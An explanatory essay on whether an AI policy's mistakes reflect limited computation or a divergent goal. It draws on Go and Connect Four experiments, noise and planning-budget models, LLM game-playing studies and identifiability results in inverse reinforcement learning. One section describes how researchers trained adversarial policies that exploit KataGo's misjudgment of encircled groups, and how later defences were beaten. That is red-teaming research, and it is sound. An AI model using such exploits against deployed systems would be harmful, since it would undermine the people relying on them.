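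Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with a perfect solver's, using 60 complete games for each program and board. In Connect Four, the standard program matched the solver on 78.5 per cent of its moves but made at least one mistake in every game. The solver ranks a quick win above a slow one, so some of these mismatches may not have changed the result. In Chomp, the program matched the solver on 60.9 per cent of its moves on a 9-by-10 board and 47.4 per cent on a 10-by-11 board. On the larger board, its first move was a mistake in every game.

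On square Chomp boards, however, the same method produced a winning move in the recorded games whenever one existed. Square boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then mirrors each of the opponent's moves. Rectangular boards have no such simple rule. A policy with a goal other than winning would have little reason to play one shape of board perfectly and another badly, so the pattern suggests limited ability.

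Kong and colleagues then changed only the training. They kept the same network design, self-play and search budget, and added a term that pulled the move probabilities towards the solver's best moves. On the 10-by-11 board, the new program played all 60 games without a mistake. The original network was therefore large enough to play perfectly on that board, but the standard training had not taught it to.

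The remedy worked less well elsewhere. The new program played 34 of 60 games perfectly on the 9-by-10 board. It played no perfect games in Connect Four, where it matched the solver on 84.9 per cent of moves. It also made mistakes in positions that a program playing perfectly from the start might never encounter. Kong and colleagues reached a small sample of 35 such positions on the 10-by-11 board by playing random moves, and the program matched the solver in only 29 of them.

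The experiment also suggests a source of bad value estimates. In Connect Four, the standard program, playing against a copy of itself, won from 14.4 per cent of the positions that were lost against perfect play, because the copy failed to take advantage. The value estimate is trained on the actual winner, so these lost positions were labelled as wins. Kong and colleagues caution that this can't fully explain the bad estimates, since the better-trained program won even more often from such positions in Connect Four, 17.4 per cent of the time. They also acknowledge that they didn't vary the amount of search or the network's design, so they haven't isolated the weak training signal as the cause.

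Bad value estimates can make the amortization gap look small. If the search in the earlier example relied on a poor estimate, it might win 0.62 instead of 0.80. The gap between search and network would then be only 0.02, even though the network would still fall 0.30 short of perfect play.

### Go programs that lose their rings

The strongest Go programs have a weakness that extensive search doesn't remove. KataGo, the best open-source program, combines a neural network with AlphaZero-style tree search and learned mainly by self-play. With only about 64 visits per move (a visit is one step of the search through a position), it plays better than any human. Yet an attacker that plays badly by ordinary standards can beat it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the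 ring until it is too late to prevent its capture.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers found the weakness by training an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and a later version could beat KataGo even when it used up to ten million. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

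In the earlier equation, the large loss here is J* − J_S, the part that search doesn't recover. If the network evaluates the ring as safe in almost every position before the capture, searching more positions mostly repeats the same error until a line of play happens to reach the capture.

A systematic error in judging whether a ring is in danger is a simpler explanation for these games than a divergent goal. KataGo's developers trained it to win, the weakness makes it lose games, and losing rings serves no other outcome that anyone has identified. Someone who saw only these games might still suspect a divergent goal, because KataGo keeps making the same kind of mistake, the mistake always has the same effect, and a huge increase in computation doesn't fix it.

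The value estimate is a forecast of who will win, so an error in it is a misjudgment rather than a divergent goal. Because the search favors moves that the estimate ranks highly, a wrong estimate does give the combined player a wrong goal in a narrow sense. But if every wrong forecast counted as a goal, any player that misjudged a position would have a divergent goal, and the term would no longer distinguish misjudging a position from aiming for a different outcome.

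Such an error can persist even after training meant to fix it. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play training games, at first 0.08 per cent, started from hand-written positions containing rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against them. One of these, which builds a larger, oblong ring, won 56 per cent of its games against KataGo's network of May 2024, even though KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

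Tseng and colleagues also tried a defence of their own, in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In each round, the defender soon learned to beat its current attacker more than 95 per cent of the time. Yet the last attacker won 42 per cent of its games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent at 512 visits. The attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences seem minor to humans, but what the network learned about one variant didn't carry over smoothly to the next.

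The same study found another weakness in KataGo that looks more like a shortage of computation. An attacker tricked the program into giving away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid it to recapture. The attacker won 91 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, but its win rate fell faster than the ring attacks' did as KataGo searched more. So more search can largely remove some of a program's mistakes but not others, and neither kind requires a divergent goal.

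Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. Ring attacks beat the transformer too, so the convolutional design isn't the cause. They think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, as in Connect Four, where copies of a program failed to punish each other's mistakes. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, rings are safe in the games used to train the value estimate.

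## Modelling a limited agent as noisy or as short of planning

If limited computation explains a policy's losses, a model of the limit should predict which mistakes the policy makes. Researchers mostly use two kinds of model. A noise model assumes the agent knows the value of every action but chooses somewhat at random, so it makes mistakes that lose a large amount of value less often than mistakes that lose a small amount. A budget model limits how much the agent can plan and computes what it would choose within that limit. The two can lead to different conclusions about an agent's goal, because mistakes that the modelled limit doesn't explain look like evidence of a different goal.

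### The noisy-rationality formula

The standard noise model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It gives the probability that the agent chooses action a as

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(b)),

where Q(a) is the value of a for the agent's goal and the sum runs over all available actions. The number β sets how strongly values affect choices. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the best action. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, credit the formula to a 1959 book on choice by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce.

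Suppose that two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.5, and β is 2. Then exp(2 × 1.0) is 7.39 and exp(2 × 0.5) is 2.72, so the agent picks the better action with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. If the values double to 2.0 and 1.0 and β halves to 1, the exponents are unchanged, so the probability is still 73%. An agent that cares twice as much about the outcome but is half as careful therefore behaves identically. We can infer only the product of β and the difference in value from an agent's choices, so β measures the agent's limits only if something other than those choices fixes the scale of the values.

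Economists use the same formula for games with several players, usually writing λ for β. The value of an action then depends on what the other players do, and they choose noisily too. To account for this, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey defined quantal response equilibrium in 1995, in which each player's choices follow the formula, given everyone else's choices.

The formula also appears in inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward it pursues. Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed a version based on the principle of maximum entropy. Among all policies that earn a given average utility, it assumes the most random one, since a less random one would add an assumption the data don't support. For a single decision, that policy is exactly the formula above, and the level of average utility determines β. For a sequence of decisions, the value of an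 action must also account for the randomness of the agent's later choices.

### An agent that usually picks the worse action

Suppose again that the two actions have values 1.0 and 0.5, but the agent picks the worse one 90% of the time. The odds of the better action are 1 to 9, so β × 0.5 = ln(1/9) ≈ −2.2, and β ≈ −4.4. A negative β describes an agent that prefers actions because they are bad for its goal. Few people would describe a merely limited agent that way, and the usual definition of quantal response equilibrium excludes negative values by requiring λ ≥ 0.

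With β restricted in this way, the closest fit is β = 0, which predicts the worse action only half the time. If the goal is changed so that the agent values the actions at 0.5 and 1.0 instead, β = 4.4 reproduces the 90%. If the agent takes the worse action in nine of ten choices, that record is about 40 times as probable under the changed goal as under the original.

The short-sighted winner from the coin example has this problem. It misjudges the position, so it always takes the action that is less likely to win. A noise model with winning as the goal gives that action at most a 50% chance, while one with coins as the goal predicts it almost every time. The fit would therefore classify a player whose goal is to win as a coin collector.

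The trouble comes from using the true values in the formula. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. In one maze, the agent can easily find the way to the orange star and goes there. In a second maze, the best route to the orange star is no longer than before but is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. Since the values haven't changed, a noise model predicts the same preference in both mazes.

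A common extension adds a default policy, q, and penalises the agent for departing from it, so the choice probabilities become proportional to q(a)·exp(β·Q(a)). *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), which studies assistance for users with limited attention and computation, uses such a model. In the 90% example, β can stay at 2 if the agent's default is to take the worse action 96% of the time. This could reasonably describe someone with a bad habit, but if the modeller can choose a new default for every situation, the formula can fit any behaviour under any goal. The default therefore has to come from other evidence, such as how the agent behaves under time pressure.

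### Noise models fitted to language models

Several recent studies have fitted the formula to language models. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) gives good reasons not to read λ as a measure of how rational each model is. In one of the paper's games, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to hold that number or a higher one, and decides when to challenge the opponent's claim. The fitted λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini.

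Part of the difficulty is that λ depends on the scale of the payoffs, so multiplying them all by ten would divide λ by ten. Language models also have a sampling temperature, which makes their output more or less random and enters the choice probabilities in the same way as λ. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also disclose that the utility formula in their fits came from a simplified version of the game, whose payoffs differ from those the language models were playing for. They found that a fixed bluffing rate for each language model, which ignores payoffs, predicted new choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium or quantal-response models they tried. That is more what one would expect from a habit than from a noisy attempt to score points.

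The same study seems to include a real case of the 90% problem. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation earns 3 points each, mutual defection earns 1 point each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. In any single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. The models cooperated about 90% of the time, and the fitted λ was zero for every model with usable answers. The match with the example isn't exact, because the fitted utility included a small term for later rounds. But a formula that mostly ranks defection first can't predict the choices of players that mostly cooperate any better than a coin toss would.

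A λ of zero literally means that the models ignored payoffs, but they may instead have put more weight on later rounds than the formula did. Nobody had told them how many rounds there would be, and cooperation can be sensible when a game has no known end.

An earlier release of the study reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2 in this game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later found that 1,498 of the model's 1,920 answers were empty because it had reached its output limit during hidden reasoning. The software had recorded each empty answer as a defection, which made the model appear fairly rational.

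The description of the game also mattered. When the researchers replaced the story about claims and bluffs with a bare account of the payoffs, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate on low numbers rose from 8% to 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. The cause isn't certain, because the new description also displayed the range of legal claims more prominently. But the incentives were the same in both versions, so a λ fitted to GPT-4o-mini's play in one would have predicted its play in the other badly.

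Some models combine noise with a limited depth of reasoning about the other player. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) sets λ = γ·k for a player that reasons k steps ahead about its opponent, where γ adjusts for the game, so deeper reasoners are less noisy by assumption. A high λ is evidence of depth only if that assumption holds. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a similar model with six rivals on games not used for fitting, and warns that the fitted depth summarizes behaviour and doesn't measure an internal reasoning process.

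### Scoring a policy against a proposed goal

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, the measure that gave the cheese-seeking mouse its scores in the first section, uses the noise formula without restricting β. To score a policy against a utility function U, one computes the choices that the formula predicts for U at every β from minus to plus infinity, and keeps the β that predicts the policy best. The score is the advantage of that prediction over guessing at random. For a single decision among n actions,

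MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log P_β(a)] − log(1/n),

where E_π is the average over the actions that the policy π actually takes.

MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is log 2, which makes the formula predict 80% too. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the score is the difference, 0.19. Doubling the utility would halve the best-fitting β and leave the score unchanged, so the scale of the utility doesn't matter here.

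To compare an intended goal with a rival, one scores the same policy against both. Suppose a Go policy faces positions with two moves, one that captures stones and one that doesn't, where one move wins and the other loses. It captures 95% of the time in every position. The scores, by my own arithmetic from the definition, would depend heavily on which positions the test includes:

| Positions | Score against winning | Score against capturing |
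|---|---|---|
| Capturing always wins | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Capturing wins in 80% and loses in 20% | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Capturing always loses | 0.49 | 0.49 |

If capturing always wins, the two goals predict the same moves and get equal scores. In the mixed set, the policy picks the winning move only 77% of the time, so capturing explains its play better. In the bottom row, the policy loses 95% of its games, but the goal of winning still scores high because the best β is negative. With a negative β, the formula predicts losing moves as accurately as it would otherwise predict winning ones.

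The policy is in the same position as the mouse that always avoids the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because their measure reflects how unlikely it is that a policy's performance on U came about by accident. They mention a simple correction that makes the score negative whenever the policy earns less utility than a random one. The score for winning in the bottom row would then be −0.49.

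The correction doesn't help with a limited player, though. A policy whose goal is to win, but which can't look far enough ahead to see which captures lose, might capture just as often. Every number in the table would then be the same, and the policy would get a negative score for the goal it was pursuing. The measure allows for different levels of competence only when the mistakes are the kind that random noise produces.

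A high score for a rival goal doesn't prove that an agent's goal diverges from the intended one. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four and computed the best policy for each version. The score against the true reward fell as the goal got wider, because more policies would have done well on it. But when they used a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the policy, the score stayed high. The best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares explains that policy better than the reward it was computed to maximize.

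The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher includes. The score can be misleadingly low if the goal involves something nobody measured, and any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions count as outcomes. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid specifying a goal. They compare the probability that a policy arises from near-optimal pursuit of a randomly drawn reward with the probability that it arises from drawing a policy at random. This might help distinguish a collection of habits from an optimizer, though their tests are preliminary and the method isn't designed to identify a policy's goal.

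*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for an agent's abilities more directly by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the capabilities it has. A model that fails at a task because it lacks the necessary skills then doesn't count as less goal-directed. This definition requires measuring each skill separately, which is often feasible for a language model's subtasks but harder for a single move in Go.

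### Giving the agent a planning budget

Jacob and colleagues replace the noise with a limit on planning, in what they call a latent inference budget model. "Latent" means that the observer doesn't see the budget and has to infer it from the agent's choices. The model assumes that an agent chooses each action as follows:

1. It draws a budget k, such as a number of steps to look ahead, from a probability distribution of its own.
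2. It runs a planning procedure for its goal R and stops when the budget runs out.
3. It chooses an action using whatever values the procedure has produced by then.

An observer who sees only the action has to add up the possibilities:

P(a) = Σ_k p(k)·π(a; R, k),

where p(k) is the probability of budget k and π(a; R, k) is the probability that a planner with goal R and budget k chooses a. Fitting the model means finding the goal and the budget probabilities that together make the recorded actions most likely. Several agents can share one goal while each has its own distribution of budgets, which suits a group of chess players who all want to win.

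Planning separately for every possible budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues require an anytime algorithm, one that can stop after any step and still give an answer. A search that looks 20 steps ahead computes the answers for 1 to 19 steps along the way, so a single run gives π for all 20 budgets. Monte Carlo tree search also has this property, since each simulation adds to the tree that earlier ones built.

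A limited planning budget can explain why the agent picks the worse action 90% of the time, without any change in its goal. Suppose a planner with a short budget misjudges the position and picks the worse action 95% of the time, while a planner with a long budget picks the better action 95% of the time. An agent that has the short budget on 94% of its moves and the long budget on the rest will pick the worse action about 90% of the time.

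One such position proves little, since a different goal would also explain the move. Positions of varying difficulty are more informative. Suppose a Go policy can make captures that lose the game through a line of 2, 6 or 12 moves. It makes the capture in 5% of the 2-move traps, 50% of the 6-move traps and 95% of the 12-move traps. Falling for any of these traps loses the game, so a noise model with winning as the goal must predict the same rate for all of them, and its best fit is 50%. A simple preference for captures also predicts a constant rate. A budget model fits all three rates if the policy reads at least 2 moves ahead 95% of the time, at least 6 moves 50% of the time and at least 12 moves 5% of the time.

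*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) selects test environments that are expected to reveal something about an agent's planning limits. It aims to infer those limits, whereas most earlier work of this kind inferred goals or beliefs.

### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tested their model on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The five agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead. They estimated the value of a position from the exits' rewards and straight-line grid distances, which ignore the walls, so looking further ahead helped them avoid dead ends.

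The budget model predicted 44% of the agents' moves in positions not used for fitting. A noise model predicted 20%, and a model that assumed every agent looked 20 steps ahead predicted 16%. The budget model also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the noise model's fitted β did not differ significantly between the agents.

These conditions were favourable because the agents planned exactly as the model assumed. The noise model may also have been a weak baseline. It scored each move by the best exit the agent could still reach afterwards, without counting the steps, so a detour would score as high as the direct route wherever the agent could turn back.

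The model recovered the budgets better than the goals, which is the more serious limitation for diagnosing a policy. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors entirely to errors in the inferred rewards of the exits. But the agents also chose partly at random, so even a perfect model could not predict every move, and the inferred rewards may not explain all the errors. Still, an accurate estimate of how far an agent looks ahead doesn't guarantee an equally accurate estimate of its goals.

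The next test used a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener tries to pick it out. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other person will understand the words. With players grouped by skill, the budget model identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time and the noise model 83.9%. With rounds of the game grouped by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. The fitted budgets were still informative, in that the weakest speakers seemed to use words literally while stronger ones sometimes took the listener's point of view into account.

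The chess test used games between people, and the budget was the number of steps in a Monte Carlo tree search. A network that imitates human moves without search predicted 42.06% of the moves. Adding a search of fixed size raised this to 43.64%. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by rating and fitted a budget distribution to each group, accuracy rose to 44.17%. A rival model that instead adjusts how closely the search follows the network's preferences reached 43.77%. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding search, and the variable budget added about half a percentage point.

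The budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. This is fairly good evidence that the model captures something about planning, because it had no information about how ratings or clocks should affect the budget.

However, the chess test does not show whether the method can discover a player's goal. In the maze and colour tests, the researchers fitted the budgets together with the rest of the model. In chess, they first trained a value function on about 6 million human moves, then kept it fixed while they fitted the budgets. They assumed that the players wanted to win, which is a safe assumption for people playing rated chess but not for a trained policy whose goal is in doubt.

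### Goals behind failed plans

People can often tell what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that does something similar. One setting is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. In one example, an agent that wants the blue gem uses its only key on the first door in the way, then finds a second locked door and can no longer reach the keys it needs.

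A model that assumes good planning has difficulty explaining this agent's behaviour, since a good planner who wanted the blue gem would have collected the other keys first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume that an agent stops searching for a plan after examining a random number of positions. It then follows a partial plan to a promising position and plans again from there. Such an agent could easily make the mistake of using up the key, because doing so brings it closer to the gem.

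The program starts with many hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the move and drops those that didn't. In the blue-gem example, more than one gem is still a plausible goal when the agent picks up its first key. The program rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the door leading there, and infers that the goal is the blue gem when the agent unlocks the first door on the way to it.

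Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at several points along ten routes, six of which involved detours or failures. The program's probabilities correlated with the average human judgment at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a noise model. On one route, the agent seemed to head for the yellow gem, then turned back to fetch a second key for the blue one. The noise model still favoured yellow, because under that model random slips make backtracking fairly likely.

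The pilot study had only eight participants, and agreement with people isn't the same as being right. On simulated routes where the researchers knew the true goal, the results were closer. Halfway along the routes in the gem maze, the program ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, and the noise model did so in 60%. Three quarters of the way along, the figures were 74% and 80%. This version of the noise model had an unfair advantage because it had access to the whole route in advance and could prepare for it. Without that access, it did no better than chance among the three gems. On the other hand, the noise model's β was fixed at 1, and the simulated agents with imperfect plans used the same planning method that the program assumed.

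The program also did reasonably well on routes from five human players, whose planning method was unknown, so the planning model doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. Three quarters of the way through, it ranked the right gem first in 79% of cases and, in a game about spelling words with blocks, the right word first in 73%.

In all these tests, the program chose from a short list of goals that included the true one. If winning were the only goal on the list, the program would treat a stone-grabbing policy as a poor planner trying to win. It would assign a bundle of habits whichever goal fitted those habits best. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this restriction by using the agent's actions to generate new goals. For example, if a player puts the block "i" on top of "n", the program might add "pink" to its hypotheses, then drop it when the player stacks "t" on "p".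 This works well for words, where a dictionary supplies the candidates, but it is much less clear what would supply them for the goals of a trained network.

### How far ahead do language models plan?

When a language model writes out its reasoning, researchers can compare the planning it writes down with the planning its choices reflect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 grid. They analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models, including DeepSeek-R1, and used another language model to turn each trace into a tree of the moves and replies the player had considered.

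They then tried to predict each move from its tree. A simple evaluation, h(s), scored a position by counting features such as two or three pieces in a row. On the player's own turn, the value of a position was

V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max V(s′),

where s′ runs over the next positions in the tree, and on the opponent's turn the maximum becomes a minimum. With γ = 1, the player judges a move entirely by where the considered lines end. With γ = 0, it looks only at the position right after its own move. A planning budget would show up here as the weight that the choices give to deeper positions.

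For every model in the comparison, the fitted γ was close to zero. The short-sighted version predicted the models' moves better than the full tree did. It alone was right 1,236 times, while the full tree alone was right 512 times. An earlier study of people playing the same game found the opposite pattern, with tree search predicting their moves better and stronger players looking further ahead.

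A good fit might be a coincidence, so Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases. When they restored only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences, the decision changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of cases. Restoring the deeper lines of play as well made almost no further difference.

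The models therefore wrote out more planning than they used, so an estimate of their budgets based on the length or depth of the text would have been much too high. Chen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The networks may be poor at carrying values back up a tree, they may rely on rules of thumb about threats, or they may have learned to discount distant positions because their predictions of those positions are unreliable. In the last case, the short horizon would be a sensible response to their limited ability to predict.

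Extra reasoning still helped GPT-OSS-120B, which played at two levels of effort with identical weights and considered more moves and won more often at the higher level. Across the models, the number of different first moves considered predicted win rate, and the depth of the lines did not improve the prediction. A budget model that counts only depth would therefore leave out the relationship between breadth and winning.

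As in the chess test, the evaluation assumed that the players were trying to make lines of four and stop the opponent from making them. The fit did adjust how much each feature counted, and models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games. A low weight on these threats may mean that the player underestimates the danger, or that it cares more about building its own lines than about avoiding a loss. The study covers only one game, so other tasks may produce a different pattern.

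A model's planning budget can also change with the prompt. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measures how many steps ahead language models can plan without being trained for the task, and finds a limit of 3 steps for Qwen3-8B and 5 for GPT-5.4. A few worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-5.4's limit to 7. Its weights hadn't changed, so a budget fitted to its behaviour with one prompt would be too low or too high for the other.

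## Why behaviour alone does not fix both goal and limits

Every method in the previous section assumed either what the agent wanted or how it planned. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because even an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation can't work out from that alone both what the agent wants and how it falls short of getting it.

### One policy, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits the explanation of a policy π into two parts. The reward function R scores each action in each situation. The planner p is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, including all its shortcuts and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains the policy if p(R) = π.

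They assume that the observer already knows π completely, so watching the agent for longer adds nothing. Even then, any reward function fits. To pair π with whatever reward one likes, it is enough to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. For the stone-grabbing Go policy, the possible explanations include these:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Winning | Reads a few moves ahead and misses slower losses |
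| Capturing stones | Reads well |
| Losing | Works like the first planner, but for the opposite of the goal it receives |
| Nothing (0 for every move) | Outputs this policy whatever the reward |
| 1 for each move this policy would make, 0 for any other | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward |

If the details are filled in correctly, all five pairs predict the same moves. The third pair comes from negating both the planner and the reward in the first. If p(R) = π, then the planner −p, which does for any reward what p would do for its negative, gives (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

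The explanations in the last three rows seem contrived, but two plausible explanations of the same behaviour can also involve opposite goals. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand that loses only if he has a pair of tens. She may want to win his money and think he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confident betting as a sign that he has them. Watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards would probably show which goal she has, but only if we assume that she would use that knowledge sensibly.

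Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, so it doesn't matter which version the observer picks. Several rewards can make the same policy optimal in one environment, but watching an optimal agent in enough other environments lets the observer tell them apart. If the agent may make mistakes, more environments don't necessarily help, because a different planner can account for whatever the agent does there.

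### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

A preference for simple explanations often solves this sort of problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue that simplicity fails here:

1. Any pair that explains π also produces π, since one only has to run the planner on the reward. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
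2. A few extra lines turn a program for π into the pair in either of the table's last two rows. These "degenerate" pairs are therefore among the shortest possible.
3. A sensible pair has to contain more information. It implies how much the agent loses by its own standard in each situation, and π alone doesn't settle that. So the sensible pair is probably longer.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward takes only a few symbols. So even if the sensible pair were the shortest, its opposite would be about as short.

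Suppose a degenerate pair takes 1,000,100 bits to describe and the sensible pair takes 1,020,000. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, the degenerate pair starts out 2¹⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the sensible one. Observing the agent's behaviour can't change that ratio, because both pairs predict the behaviour perfectly.

The first, second and fourth steps are close to proofs, though they require a programming language in which the basic operations are short, because one could design a language that writes the true pair as a single symbol. The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence about people, such as the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number changes how much someone will pay. A description of a sensible planner would have to include how strong the bias is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than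 for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. It is less clear that the conjecture holds for a trained network.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. A penalty on slow programs would penalise the planner in the last row, which runs the policy once for every possible move to compute the rewards, but a slightly longer planner can recognise a reward of this form and run the policy just once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the pairs in the last two rows, but not a mixture that uses one of these pairs in some situations and the other elsewhere.

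People do often agree about what someone wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that these people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. These **normative assumptions**, as they call them, concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One, built into the noise formula with β ≥ 0, is that the agent doesn't favour actions because they are bad for its goal. This excludes the third row of the table. Another, built into a planning budget, is that the agent does the best it can with the values its limited search produces.

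Researchers could also learn the planner from tasks where they already know the goal, then use it to infer the goal in tasks where they don't. They would have to assume that the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish learning the planner and the reward in separate steps from learning both at once from a single stream of behaviour, which is the case Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers. Skalse and Abate note that an earlier attempt to learn them in separate steps met significant practical difficulties.

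### How wrong the assumed planner may be

No assumption about the planner will be exactly right, so it matters how far it can be wrong before the inferred goal is wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for the standard models. Suppose that the agent really turns rewards into behaviour by a rule g, while the observer believes the rule is f. If the agent's true reward is R₂, the observer sees the policy g(R₂) and settles on a reward R₁ that would produce the same policy under f. The model f is **robust to misspecification** with g if, for all rewards,

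f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂,

where ≡ means "close enough". (The definition also requires that f give a close enough answer when it is correct, and that f be able to produce every policy that g can.) Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. Under the weaker one, the two rewards must have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order.

The model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour isn't robust to any error, even by the weaker standard. It treats every action as optimal, so it counts every mistake as part of the goal. If a Go policy that aims to win makes a losing capture, this model can only infer a reward for which that capture was the best move.

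The noise model tolerates much more. By the weaker standard, it works as long as the agent's most probable actions in each situation are the best ones and every action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose an agent plays the best of three moves half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, although one is a slight slip and the other a blunder. Under the noise model, the slip and the blunder wrongly come out as equally bad, but the best move still ranks first. By the stronger standard, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β.

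This protects an observer watching a careless agent, but not one watching the short-sighted winner in the coin example, because that winner's most probable action is the worse one.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong **discount rate**, which sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes, or to wrong dynamics, which describe what each action leads to. For example, an agent's reward could include a bonus for entering certain situations and a penalty for leaving them. If the penalty exactly cancels the bonus after discounting at the agent's own rate, the agent behaves as it would without them, so its behaviour doesn't reveal whether its reward includes them. At another discount rate, the bonus and penalty no longer cancel out, and the reward that includes them can favour a different policy. An observer who assumes the wrong rate may therefore infer a reward with the wrong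 optimal policies. Skalse and Abate found this surprising because researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

The result is strict because it requires exactly the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to give roughly the right policies, but leave that case to future work. The result can also fail when the observer knows more about the reward. For example, if only one step in the environment carries any reward, the discount rate does not affect which policies are optimal.

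### Short sight or impatience?

An observer who assumes the wrong discount rate can infer the wrong goal. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or 2 points three steps later, and it multiplies a reward's value by 0.7 for each step of delay. The later reward is worth 2 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.69 points now, so the agent takes the single point. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 would expect it to wait, because 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.46. To explain the choice, this observer has to conclude that the agent values the later reward at less than 1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 points before discounting, when the true value is 2.

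A short planning horizon can have the same effect. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat bounded planning as a type of discounting in which a reward has full weight up to step n and no weight after that. The same formula describes an agent with limited computation, which wants to win but can't see past step n, and an agent with a divergent goal, which sees the whole game but doesn't care what happens after step n. They also show that when an agent doesn't discount by a constant factor per step, its behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to determine the right optimal policy, even when the observer has the correct model of the agent.

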